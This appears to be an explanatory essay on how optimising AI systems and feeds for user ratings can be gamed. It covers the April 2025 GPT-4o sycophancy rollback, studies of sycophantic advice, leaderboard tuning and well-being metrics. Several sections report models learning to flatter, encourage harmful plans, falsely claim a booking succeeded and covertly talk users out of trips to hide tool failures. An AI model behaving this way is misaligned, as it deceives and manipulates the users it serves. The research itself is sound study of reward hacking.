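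Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) write in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that developers want ratings from ordinary users as well as from paid annotators because users' ratings are free, suit a company that wants satisfied customers, and let a model adapt to each person. Adapting to each person is also a danger, because users tell the model about their lives, while annotators usually reveal nothing about themselves. A model trained on users' ratings can therefore learn which people reward which replies.

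### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. It thinks these ratings probably amplified the shift towards flattery, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

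An invented example shows how adding new signals can make a flattering reply outscore a candid one. The main signal scores the candid reply 0.20 higher, and two new signals each score the flattering reply 0.15 higher. If the developer adds either new signal alone, the candid reply still scores 0.05 higher overall, but if the developer adds both, the flattering reply scores 0.10 higher.

OpenAI's tests missed the model's flattery for two reasons. The model did well in offline tests, which run it on stored prompts, but none of them measured flattery. OpenAI also gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. It judges these trials by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so thumbs ratings were both a training target and a measure of the trial's success. Any bias towards agreeable replies would have raised the ratings in both training and the trial.

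Expert testers' opinions were the nearest thing to a held-out measure, and some testers said the model felt "slightly off". They were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery, and OpenAI launched the model because users had responded well. By Sunday 27 April the company had seen enough to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began a full rollback that took about 24 hours. It has since promised to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour even when user trials look good.

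The episode is good evidence that a trial based on ratings can't check a model trained on ratings. It is weaker evidence of how much damage the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data did, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment.

### Do people prefer flattery?

Chatbots also flattered people before that update. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models, including a version of GPT-4o from November 2024. On about 3,000 requests for personal advice, the models endorsed the user's past or planned actions 48% more often than human advisers did. The models were also tested on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are in the wrong. The forum had judged the author to be at fault in every one of these posts, but the models sided with the author 51%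 of the time.

The 51% is weaker evidence than it looks. The study's 2025 preprint explains that the models had to choose between two verdicts, so a model guessing at random would also have sided with the author about half the time. Testing the models on posts whose authors the forum had judged to be in the right would help to separate flattery from poor judgement. The advice requests are better evidence, because Cheng and colleagues compared the models' replies to these requests with replies that people had written.

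Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute in which forum users had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how people who got flattering replies differed from the others.

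| Experiment | People | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship | Rating of the reply, on a 7-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying the reply's warmth | 804 | +62% | −28% | +0.64 |
| Imagined dispute, varying whether the adviser was said to be human | 801 | +43% | −21% | +0.90 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +25% | −10% | +0.46 |

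Among people who got the critical chatbot, 75% apologised or admitted fault in their letters to the other person, compared with 50% of those who got the flattering one. People also trusted the flattering chatbot more and said they were more likely to use it again.

Many participants called the flattering chatbot fair or objective. Stanford (2026), in its summary of the research, suggests one reason is that the models rarely told users outright that they were right, and instead expressed approval in neutral, academic language. When a user asked whether it was wrong to pretend to their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed, a model replied that this seemed to "stem from a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics of your relationship".

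The experiments did not include a balanced reply, which is the kind that matters most for training. In the live chat, Cheng and colleagues told one chatbot to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and unacceptable. Some of the difference in ratings may therefore reflect a dislike of being criticised, and a tactful but candid chatbot might have scored as well as the flattering one. The researchers had tried neutral replies but found that people often read them as approval. They had also deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts, so some of the people who became surer that they were in the right may have been correct. The study measured what people intended just after the conversation, not whether they later made up with the other person.

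In a July 2026 letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Shaoshuai Meng agrees that flattery is a predictable result of training on users' preferences but questions the method. Cheng and colleagues concede in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that any single human baseline is imperfect, since people use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and an assistant. They add that their findings held when they used crowdworkers' judgements instead. They leave open whether friends of the person asking would have been more or less supportive than strangers.

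### What a model learns from thumbs alone

Cheng and colleagues measured what people reward but did not study what a model learns from those rewards. Williams and colleagues had studied that in 2024. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely, and had other AI models play users and rate its replies. After each round of conversations, they trained the model to produce more replies like those with a thumbs-up and fewer like those with a thumbs-down, until the ratings stopped rising.

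| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| A user in a therapy-style chat wants to do something harmful, such as taking drugs | Support for the plan | Encourage it |
| A user asks for a booking, but the booking tool fails | Not hearing about the failure | Claim that the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of the trip |
| A user is unsure about trying something harmful, such as smoking | A good experience after trying it | Leave out the drawbacks |
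| A user asks about a political issue | Agreement | Agree strongly, however extreme the view |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the therapy setting, the ratings were a poor measure from the start because the simulated users wanted encouragement. In the booking setting, they were closer to a measure that got worse. Before training, a confirmation message was good evidence that the booking existed, so users had reason to give it a thumbs-up. Training made the message unreliable evidence, but users still rated messages in the same way.

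Williams and colleagues then made the therapy setting more realistic by having most users reward good advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged them, while advising everyone else properly. It did this even if the descriptions did not call those users gullible. Someone who read 100 random conversations would see only about two with such users, and might take them for isolated mistakes. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity detected no difference between this model and the original.

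The remedies were only partly effective. Mixing in safety examples, even as three-quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, though it improved scores on the standard tests. Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking setting, however, the trained model stopped claiming false successes and instead discouraged users from travelling, for example by raising doubts about the weather. This is harder to detect because each message looks like ordinary advice.

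The study by Williams and colleagues shows what can happen when a model is trained only on thumbs ratings and some users reward harmful behaviour. It doesn't measure how many real users do so, and Williams and colleagues call its smoking setting unrealistic. The study didn't test real people, but it cites work by Wen and colleagues, who found with human raters that training on feedback can make models better at persuading people that wrong answers are right.

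The models are also old now. Williams and colleagues found similar behaviour in the larger Gemma-2 models, but those too date from 2024. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-5, between March and August 2025 and found that flattery was common across the group. Companies train such models on many signals, though, so we can't tell from those results how much of the flattery came from ratings.

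### Votes on a public leaderboard

Companies also compete for ratings in public. On Chatbot Arena (later LMArena), anyone can type a prompt, read replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site ranks models by Bradley–Terry score, and a high rank brings publicity.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined 2 million of these contests and found that the site let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, which has competing models on the site.

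Picking the best of many versions raises the score partly through luck. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The gap was within the margin of error, so a company with two attempts could have gained four places by chance. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The researchers also simulated the gain from private testing but reported it inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

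According to The Decoder, LMArena replied that the study contained factual errors, that its ranking includes only the released model and not results from private tests, and that submitting many versions brings no automatic advantage. If the site scores a released model only on new votes, the part of its private score that came from luck should disappear. But a company that releases whichever of 27 versions voters like best has still optimised for their taste. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena also defends showing the best models more often, on the grounds that this gives users better replies. This practice also gives the companies behind those models more data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data.

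To test how much such data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on different mixtures of examples. With no data from the site, the model won 23.5% of comparisons with a rival on prompts taken from the site. With 30% it won 42.7%, and with 70% it won 49.9%. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, barely changed, going from 66.5% to 64.4% and then 65.9%. Singh and colleagues see this as a warning of overfitting, meaning that a model learns the peculiarities of one test instead of improving in general. That is plausible but not proven, because an AI model judged the comparisons and a chatbot can become more useful to the site's visitors without learning more facts.

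Llama 4 Maverick is the best-known case of a model tuned for these votes. It reached second place in early April 2025, puzzling users who thought it was worse than models ranked below it. The press report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* gives a likely explanation, that Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed from the one it released to the public. Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations to AI developers, describes Maverick's replies as full of bullet points, bold text and emojis, even when someone asked it the time.

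Surge AI also checked 500 votes from the site and disagreed with 52% of them. But the company has a commercial interest in making free votes look unreliable, and two careful judges often disagree when the replies are about equally good. A better check would use questions with a known answer and count how often voters chose the wrong reply because it was longer or more attractively laid out.

LMArena's September 2025 policy limits the leaderboard to generally available models. That should stop a company from winning votes with one model and releasing another. But a company can still tune its public model to voters' taste, for example by adding bullet points and emojis, and all its users would then get answers in that style.

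### Changing the rater

A model could also raise its score by changing people's tastes instead of adapting to them. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), Krueger and colleagues consider a recommender that engineers judge by how accurately it predicts clicks. It can improve by learning what users like or by making users more predictable. The researchers call the second incentive "hidden" when the system behaves as if the incentive did not exist. They warn that a change in the training method can cause the system to start acting on it, even if nobody has changed the goal.

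Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) argue in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that a system trained to maximise results over a long period has a direct incentive to change users' preferences. In an invented example, a user loves opera, but the app has few good opera clips, so opera satisfies them in half of their sessions. If the app shows them football instead, they are satisfied in only 2 of the first 10 sessions, but they acquire the taste, and football then satisfies them in 90% of sessions.

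| Satisfied sessions | Keep showing opera | Switch to football |
|---|---|---|
| After 10 sessions | 5 | 2 |
| After 100 sessions | 50 | 83 |

A system trained on the first 10 sessions would keep showing opera, and one trained on all 100 would switch to football. By then the user would truthfully say in a survey that they enjoy football. That isn't obviously wrong, since people often acquire new tastes and are glad of it.

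Carroll and colleagues propose using a model of users, trained on past behaviour, to estimate how a recommender would change people before it is launched. They would then penalise changes outside a "safe" range, which could, for example, be the changes that would have happened without the system. But the past behaviour usually comes from people whom an earlier recommender was already influencing, so it may not show how their tastes would have developed without one.

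The evidence that a system can learn to win good ratings without giving good service comes from simulations. Krueger and colleagues used an artificial recommendation environment, and Carroll and colleagues used predicted users. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) cites research in which shopping recommendations changed what real people bought. This research shows that recommendations influence people, but not that a system learned to reshape their tastes because doing so raised its score.

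Cheng and colleagues' live chat study is more relevant. After eight rounds with a flattering chatbot, real people were surer that they had been right and also rated the chatbot more highly, so a system trained to win ratings could benefit from changing users' opinions of themselves. But the researchers had instructed the chatbot to flatter, so the study doesn't show that a model would learn to do this by itself. Williams and colleagues trained models over conversations of up to 10 steps, where such strategies should be most rewarded, and found little more harm than with one or two steps. They attribute this to unstable training and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective.

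In its first statement after the rollback, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Measuring satisfaction over a longer period can capture regret that a thumbs-up misses. But a longer period is also when Carroll and colleagues expect a system to gain from changing its users.

### What ratings still measure

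Ratings also carry information about quality. OpenAI, which had reason to blame the thumbs signal, still calls it often useful and says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Singh and colleagues accept that a model's ability is an important factor in its place on the leaderboard. In the simulated therapy chats, most users rewarded good advice and kept getting it, even though the same training taught the model to encourage the other 2%.

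People also reject flattery when it is obvious. The GPT-4o update caused a public backlash within days, although users in the earlier trial had seemed to like it. Ratings may therefore limit obvious flattery but still reward flattery that sounds like a neutral assessment. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people might like sycophantic replies less if the flattery were pointed out. A developer could test this by labelling such replies and asking for ratings again.

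As with hospital patients, how reliable a user's rating is probably depends on what they can check. Someone who asks for code can run it before rating the reply, but someone who asks whether they treated a friend badly has little to check the answer against. A thumbs-down can also mislead, as when the simulated users in the booking setting rated the model down for admitting that the tool had failed. Ratings given a day later would have exposed the false confirmations, because the users would have found that they had no ticket. They would not have exposed the model's other tactic, because a user who had decided not to travel would never have learned that the tool had failed.

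## Could well-being itself be the target?

Ratings of a video or a chatbot's reply miss any harm that comes later, or that the person never connects with the product. Asking people how their lives are going can reveal such harm even if they don't know its cause. Well-being is also closer to what people value than clicks, survey answers or agreement. But feeds affect it so slowly and so slightly that a platform can't use it to guide day-to-day decisions.

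### How researchers measure well-being

Life satisfaction questions ask people to judge their life as a whole. Britain's Office for National Statistics asks, "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?", with answers from 0 to 10. Mood questions ask people how they feel right now, often several times a day, so the answers depend less on memory. A validated scale combines several questions, and researchers have checked it against other evidence, such as doctors' diagnoses. The WHO-5, the World Health Organization's five-question scale, asks how often in the past two weeks people have felt cheerful, calm and active, woken up rested, and had a daily life full of things that interest them.

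Public bodies often combine answers like these with official statistics, as in the OECD's Better Life Index. Whether recommendations improve well-being may depend on what they recommend. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) cites researchers at Telefónica who found that matching a health app's suggested activities to each user's personality could improve well-being. Most feeds recommend things to look at, which probably affect a person's life less than things to do.

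That distance makes well-being hard for creators to game. A creator can word a video's ending to win a good survey answer, but has almost no influence over whether a viewer wakes up rested. The people who run the survey can influence the score much more. The economist Angus Deaton studied a daily poll of Americans during the financial crisis and reported in 2012 that asking political questions first lowered people's ratings of their own lives by far more than the crisis did. A company that wrote its own well-being survey could therefore raise the score by reordering the questions.

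### How little a feed moves it

Cunningham and colleagues say that a ranking change usually shifts broad measures by at most 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months, which is small for any one person. If life satisfaction has a standard deviation of 2 points, that is 0.1 of a point, as if one user in ten had answered 7 instead of 6. Such an effect could still matter a great deal across hundreds of millions of users, but an experiment has to be large to detect it.

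The table shows how large an experiment must be to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level. The last column assumes that 2% of people answer.

| True effect, in standard deviations | Answers needed in each group | People to ask in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6,300 | 310,000 |
| 0.03 | 17,400 | 870,000 |
| 0.01 | 157,000 | 7.8 million |

Surveying the same people before the change could cut these numbers by about half. Even so, a platform that tests many ranking changes at once could not survey this many people about each one and then wait months for the effect to appear. Facebook's staff had a milder version of this problem with questions about satisfaction with Facebook. Cunningham and colleagues report that an internal document from 2020 called these questions "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions".

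Platforms can improve narrower measures more easily than general well-being. One platform said at a workshop that it could reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers but found it quite difficult to increase general well-being. When Instagram hid the number of likes on posts, 2% fewer people reported comparing themselves unfavourably with others, and general well-being didn't change. An average can also hide a large effect on a small group, since a 1% average change may be a 10% change for a tenth of users and none for the rest.

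### The 2020 election experiments

The best-known tests of how feeds affect broad outcomes took place on Facebook and Instagram between September and December 2020, around the US presidential election. Academics worked with Meta and consenting users. One experiment replaced the usual ranking with a chronological feed, another removed reshared posts, and a third showed people less content from sources that shared their politics.

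*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) found that the chronological feed contained more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms, and less uncivil content on Facebook. None of the three experimental changes detectably reduced polarisation, and removing reshares lowered political knowledge, according to Reason's *Our News Feeds Ourselves* (2023).

Cunningham (2023) objects to summarising these results as "no effect". He argues that the phrase was shorthand for no effect larger than about 0.03 standard deviations, and that it kept readers from asking what the experiments had ruled out. A harm of 0.02 standard deviations could have gone unnoticed. The experiments measured political attitudes, so their results may not carry over to well-being.

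A companion study did measure how people felt. It drew on 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, according to *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election*. Some deactivated their accounts for the six weeks before the election, while a control group did so for only the first week. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* reports that the longer break improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook users and 0.041 for Instagram users. Exploratory analysis suggested that the Facebook effect came from people over 35 and the Instagram effect from women under 25.

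If five more weeks without Facebook improves people's emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations, reordering its posts will probably improve it by less. Reordering could in principle do more, because people who leave Facebook also lose whatever is good about it, but no published experiment has found a feed that does.

### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

The most thorough outside test of alternative rankings included well-being. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) report a six-month experiment with 9,386 people during and after the 2024 US presidential campaign. Participants installed a browser extension that sent the first few dozen posts on Facebook, X or Reddit to the researchers' server, which could reorder, remove or add posts before they appeared. A control group kept the platforms' own order. The others each got one of five new rankings, three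 of which had won a competition judged by academics.

Participants answered surveys when they joined, just before the election and just before the inauguration. The surveys included the WHO-5 and questions about recent experiences on each platform, such as making a meaningful connection or seeing something "bad for the world". The table gives the changes in standard deviations. A fall in polarisation is an improvement, while a fall in the experience score means worse experiences. Asterisks mark results significant at the 5% level.

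| Ranking | Polarisation | Experiences | Well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move constructive posts and comments up | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.006 |
| Do the same, and move insults and outrage down | −0.042* | −0.016 | +0.003 |
| Replace political posts with ones that defy party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | +0.013 |
| Replace political posts with ones both parties should value | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.013 |
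| Add news from 95 reliable outlets | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.016 |
| All five together | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.003 |

The margin of error for well-being across all five rankings runs from about −0.04 to +0.03. The experiment would therefore probably have detected a change as large as the one from leaving Facebook, but not a change half that size.

Stray and colleagues emphasise the fall in polarisation, which they compare to undoing about two and a half years of its growth in the United States. The evidence for this fall is weaker than the evidence that people's experiences got worse. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *Dependent Variables*, a list of planned measures, the organisers said they would correct for testing many outcomes. Under a strict correction for the ten main outcomes, a result would need a p-value below 0.005. The standard errors imply p-values of about 0.02 for polarisation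 and 0.002 for experiences, so only the worsening of experiences would meet that threshold.

The ranking that added news reduced polarisation the most but also worsened people's experiences the most, so a platform guided by the experience questions would have rejected it. The project's summary, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, suggests that more news about the other party may be depressing, or that the rankings did poorly because the team had not tested them on users first.

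The extension worked only on desktop computers, although people mostly use social media on phones. Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, partly because creators would then post more constructively. Creators might also learn what the classifiers reward. The team had already dropped one classifier, meant to recognise nuance, because it mostly responded to comment length. Chatbot developers have found the same fault in models that predict ratings.

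The researchers contacted over 250,000 people and spent more than $400,000 on recruitment, and only 3,739 completed the last survey. A platform could recruit its own users for much less, but it would still have to wait months to learn what effect a change had.

### Building a faster stand-in

A company that adopted well-being as its goal would need something quicker to guide its launches and its value function. Economists have a method for building one. Susan Athey, Raj Chetty and colleagues set it out in *The Surrogate Index* (2019), which shows how to estimate a long-term effect from several short-term measures:

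1. Find past data that contain both the short-term measures and the long-term outcome, and fit a formula that predicts the outcome from the measures.
2. Run a short experiment and record only the short-term measures.
3. Apply the formula to everyone in the experiment. The difference between the average predictions for the two groups is the estimated long-term effect.

Athey and colleagues tried this on a job-training programme in California. With a year and a half of employment records, they could have estimated its effect on employment over nine years.

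The method assumes that the change being tested affects the long-term outcome only through the short-term measures. Among people with the same short-term measures, being in the treated group should not predict the outcome. The relationship between those measures and the outcome in the past data must also hold in the experiment.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that users who call 50% of their sessions good rate their lives at 7.0 on average, and those who call 60% good rate them at 7.1. If a new feature raises the share of good sessions from 50% to 60%, the index predicts a gain of 0.1 in life satisfaction. But the two ratings may be linked only because cheerful people give higher ratings to both. If so, raising session ratings would not improve life satisfaction, and the index was a poor measure from the start.

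Optimisation can then make a sound index unreliable. Suppose that better sessions improve people's lives, and that engineers try 100 features and keep the ones that raise the index most. Some of those features will have improved the sessions, but others will have raised only the ratings, for instance by showing a funny video just before the question. Users who see the video call 60% of their sessions good but still rate their lives at 7.0, so the assumption fails for features that the search is likely to pick. Creators can also break the assumption once they learn what earns a good session rating.

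The best evidence that such an index can guide real decisions comes from an easier case. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests at Netflix* (2023) used 14 days of data to predict effects at 63 days, and its conclusions matched the directly measured ones about 95% of the time. But the short-term measures were earlier readings of the same outcome, and nine weeks leaves little time for a relationship to break down. A formula that predicts next year's life satisfaction from this week's session ratings has to predict a different outcome, much further ahead.

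A platform could check its index by keeping a holdback group that doesn't get its changes, surveying that group and other users about their well-being after six months, and comparing the real difference with the predicted one. If the index predicted a gain of 0.05 standard deviations and the true gain were half that, the company would need about 25,000 responses from each group to have a good chance of detecting the shortfall. A large platform could do this once or twice a year for all its changes together, but could hardly do it for each change.

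### Can a country aim for happiness?

Economists have argued about the same problem with national happiness scores. In *Should National Happiness Be Maximized?* (2007), Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer oppose making such a score the goal of policy. They think citizens would have a reason to misreport their happiness to push policy in the direction they want, and governments would have a reason to manipulate the figures. Frey and Jana Gallus add in *Subjective Well-Being and Policy* (2013) that this would happen even if the index had been accurate before it became a goal.

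Richard Layard, a British economist who has long argued that government should aim for well-being, wants ministers to fund the policies that raise it most per pound spent. Britain's Treasury has adopted part of this idea. Its 2021 guidance values a one-point rise in one person's life satisfaction for one year at about £13,000, which lets officials compare different kinds of projects without setting a target for the national average.

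Supporters of this approach have good answers to Frey and his colleagues. A respondent in a survey of thousands has almost no influence on the result and seldom knows which policy it will affect, so they have little reason to lie. An independent statistics office can stop ministers from controlling the questions. Governments are also tempted to manipulate unemployment figures, but few people conclude that they should stop trying to reduce unemployment. Frey and his colleagues argue from incentives rather than from a case in which a country's happiness figures were distorted this way, so it is hard to say how large the effect would be.

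These answers help a platform less than they help a government. A company usually runs its own surveys and chooses which results to publish, so nothing stops its managers from skewing the figures. Its average can also rise just because unhappy users have left. Users might also exaggerate if they learned that reporting misery brought them fewer adverts. An outside body that surveyed both current and former users would remove most of these problems, but the measure would be even slower.

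### Drift without manipulation

Well-being scores can also stop reflecting people's circumstances even when everyone answers honestly. One reason is adaptation, the tendency to get used to good and bad events. In a 2008 study that followed people in Germany for 20 years, Andrew Clark and colleagues found that life satisfaction mostly returned to its earlier level after marriage, divorce, the death of a spouse or the birth of a child. Unemployment was the main exception, particularly for men.

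Suppose a new feed gives people an extra hour of sleep. Their well-being scores might rise for three months and then fall back, although they still sleep longer. An analyst with only the scores couldn't tell whether the benefit had gone or people had stopped noticing it.

People can also change how they use the scale. Someone who called an ordinary week a 7 may call the same week a 6 after a year of looking at other people's holidays, even if they feel no different during the week. If this happened to everybody, a holdback group would solve the problem, because both groups' ratings would drift together. But if the new feed caused the shift, the comparison would record it as a loss of well-being, even if people enjoyed life as much as before and only judged it by a higher standard. Asking about mood during the day as well as overall satisfaction would help to distinguish a higher standard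 from a real loss.

### Well-being and chatbots

Chatbots might affect well-being more than feeds do, because some people confide in them. The most substantial trial from 2025 is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, by researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. It randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks through text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice. The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

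The voice versions seemed better than text for loneliness and dependence at first, but the advantage shrank among people who used them heavily. People who chose to spend more time with the chatbot, in any version, ended the trial lonelier and more dependent on it. That doesn't show that the chatbot made them lonely, because lonely people may use it more. The trial also can't show whether people would have been better off without a chatbot, because everyone in it used one.

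No developer appears to have said that it trains a model on measurements of users' well-being. In October 2025 OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance to the standard safety tests it runs before releasing a model. Those tests grade the model's replies, which takes far less time than following users for months, and developers can train against the same grades. Only a longer trial could measure whether replies that pass leave people less dependent.

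## Do several different signals resist gaming better than one?

Platforms combine many signals because well-being surveys are too slow to guide a ranking system, survey answers about single items are scarce, and clicks are easy to attract with a misleading title. The signals' errors should partly cancel, and anyone gaming the ranking should have to raise several scores instead of one. How well this works depends on how the platform combines the signals and whether their errors differ.

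### Averages, minimums and medians

Suppose a platform scores every video on three signals, such as predicted survey answers, predicted watch time and bridging agreement.

| Video | Its three scores | Average | Minimum | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Worthless, but its maker has gamed one signal | 9, 0, 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Good, but one signal is badly wrong about it | 6, 6, 1 | 4.3 | 1 | 6 |
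| Worthless, with a trick that adds 3 to every signal | 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Averaging the signals ranks the worthless video above the honest one because one of its three signals was gamed, even though the other two are accurate. Taking the minimum corrects this, but it also ranks the good video below the honest one because of a single faulty reading. This problem grows as signals are added. If each signal independently has a 5% chance of being badly wrong about a video, 14% of videos will have at least one bad reading with three signals, and 40% will with ten.

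The median ranks the first three videos correctly, though a maker who games two of the three signals would beat it. None of the rules stops a trick that raises all three. A video that makes viewers feel clever without teaching them anything might do so, because they would watch to the end, rate it well in a survey and approve of it whatever their politics.

### How far errors cancel

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, start from a standard formula for the error in an average. For J signals whose errors each have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ with one another,

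variance of the average's error = σ² × (1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J).

If the errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), the variance falls to σ²/J. If ρ is above 0, the variance never falls below ρσ², however many signals the platform adds.

In the earlier example, value and error each had a variance of 1, and the best of the 1,000 items had a value of 3.2. The table gives the true value of the item that a system would pick from that pool by averaging several signals.

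| Signals averaged | Unrelated errors | Errors with a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| 9 | 3.1 | 2.6 |

Three signals with unrelated errors do better than nine whose errors overlap. Even an unlimited number of overlapping signals would give a result below 2.7.

Afrin and Shihab also derive an upper limit on how far the winning item's score overstates its value, on average. The limit grows with the square root of the product of the error variance and the logarithm of the number of candidates. Going from 10 candidates to 1,000 triples the logarithm, and using three signals with unrelated errors cuts the variance to a third, so the limit stays the same. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, three signals offset an increase from 10 candidates to only about 32.

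A platform's signals are likely to overlap. Both of Meta's survey models take predicted likes and shares as inputs, so if those predictions are wrong about a video, the survey predictions will probably be wrong in the same direction. A survey question also adds little if the company chose it because it agreed with existing measures.

### Choosing the weights

Companies usually set the weights in a value function by testing a few options and using their judgement. *Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) works out what the weights should be, based on how well each signal tracks value, how hard it is for content makers to raise, and how noisy the system's predictions of it are.

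In their model, two makers compete for the top place in one user's feed, and one has the better item. A signal tracks value well if its expected score is much higher for the better item. When the noise in one signal is unrelated to the noise in another, the weights most likely to put the better item first are

weight on a signal ∝ (how well it tracks value) / (variance of its prediction error).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a predicted survey answer differs by 0.6 between the better and the worse item, with an error variance of 4, while a predicted like differs by 0.3, with a variance of 0.5. Dividing each difference by its variance gives 0.15 for the survey answer and 0.6 for the like, so the like should get four times the weight, even though it differs half as much between the items. If engineers collected enough survey answers to cut the survey prediction's variance from 4 to 1,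 the two signals would deserve equal weight. Platforms therefore have good reason to give survey predictions modest weights while those predictions remain weak, and to spend money on improving them.

The best weights for the user don't depend on how easy each signal is to game. Each maker puts effort into a signal in proportion to its weight divided by the difficulty of raising it. Both makers find each signal equally hard to raise and compete for the same prize, so they make the same effort and it cancels out. The better item therefore comes first as often as it would without gaming. The makers are worse off, because they have to work just to keep up with each other, so weights that suited them would favour signals that are hard to game.

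This conclusion depends on the assumption that all makers find it equally hard to raise a given signal. If a seller of fake cures can win good survey answers more easily than a doctor can, their efforts don't cancel out, and the platform should reduce the weight on survey answers. The model also assumes that tricks don't spoil the item for the user, whereas Immorlica and colleagues assume that users dislike them. Milli and colleagues note that their result would fail if makers' effort improved quality.

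They tested their formula on about 70 million web links shared on Facebook. Users could respond to a link with one of six reactions: like, love, haha, wow, sorry or anger. The researchers treated "love" as the best sign of value and judged the others by how closely they correlated with it. Each month in 2017, they calculated weights from the previous month's data and used them to rank the most-viewed links. They compared these rankings with two alternatives, one that ignored noise and one that used Facebook's actual weights, in which every emoji counted five times as much as a like.

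The formula's weights scored best on the researchers' own measure of value, but that measure adds up the same reactions, so the result mainly shows that allowing for noise helps. The top links also contained less misinformation and came from better websites. This is stronger evidence, because those judgements came from fact-checkers and expert ratings, which played no part in setting the weights. The researchers ranked old links, so publishers had no chance to respond to the new weights.

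### What the signals leave out

The weights can only balance things that the signals measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, used this problem to explain why so many firms pay fixed wages even when they could measure output well and employees would respond strongly to bonuses. They argued that most jobs involve several tasks that compete for the employee's attention. A bonus for the task that is easy to measure draws effort away from the others, so if those matter enough, the firm may do better with a small bonus or none.

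Suppose someone who makes history videos works 40 hours a week and, left alone, would spend 20 checking facts and 20 editing. If the ranking rewards predicted answers to a survey that viewers take before they could discover a mistake, the maker has a reason to move hours from checking to editing. Adding watch time to the formula strengthens that incentive because it rewards editing too, but adding an assessment of accuracy would help. The number of signals therefore matters less than whether they cover the work that makers are neglecting. If nobody can measure accuracy cheaply, the next best remedy is to weaken the reward for editing.

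A platform can't exactly copy a fixed wage, because creators will always compete for views. But it can give a signal less weight or cap the bonus for scoring well on it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) make a similar argument about AI systems in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, using a feed as their example. Its designers value the sum of four scores, for advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the scores can't add up to more than 100, a limit that represents users' finite attention and screen space. The scores below are invented but stay within that limit, and none can fall below 0.

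| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 16 |
| After some optimisation | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| After optimising the first two fully | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |
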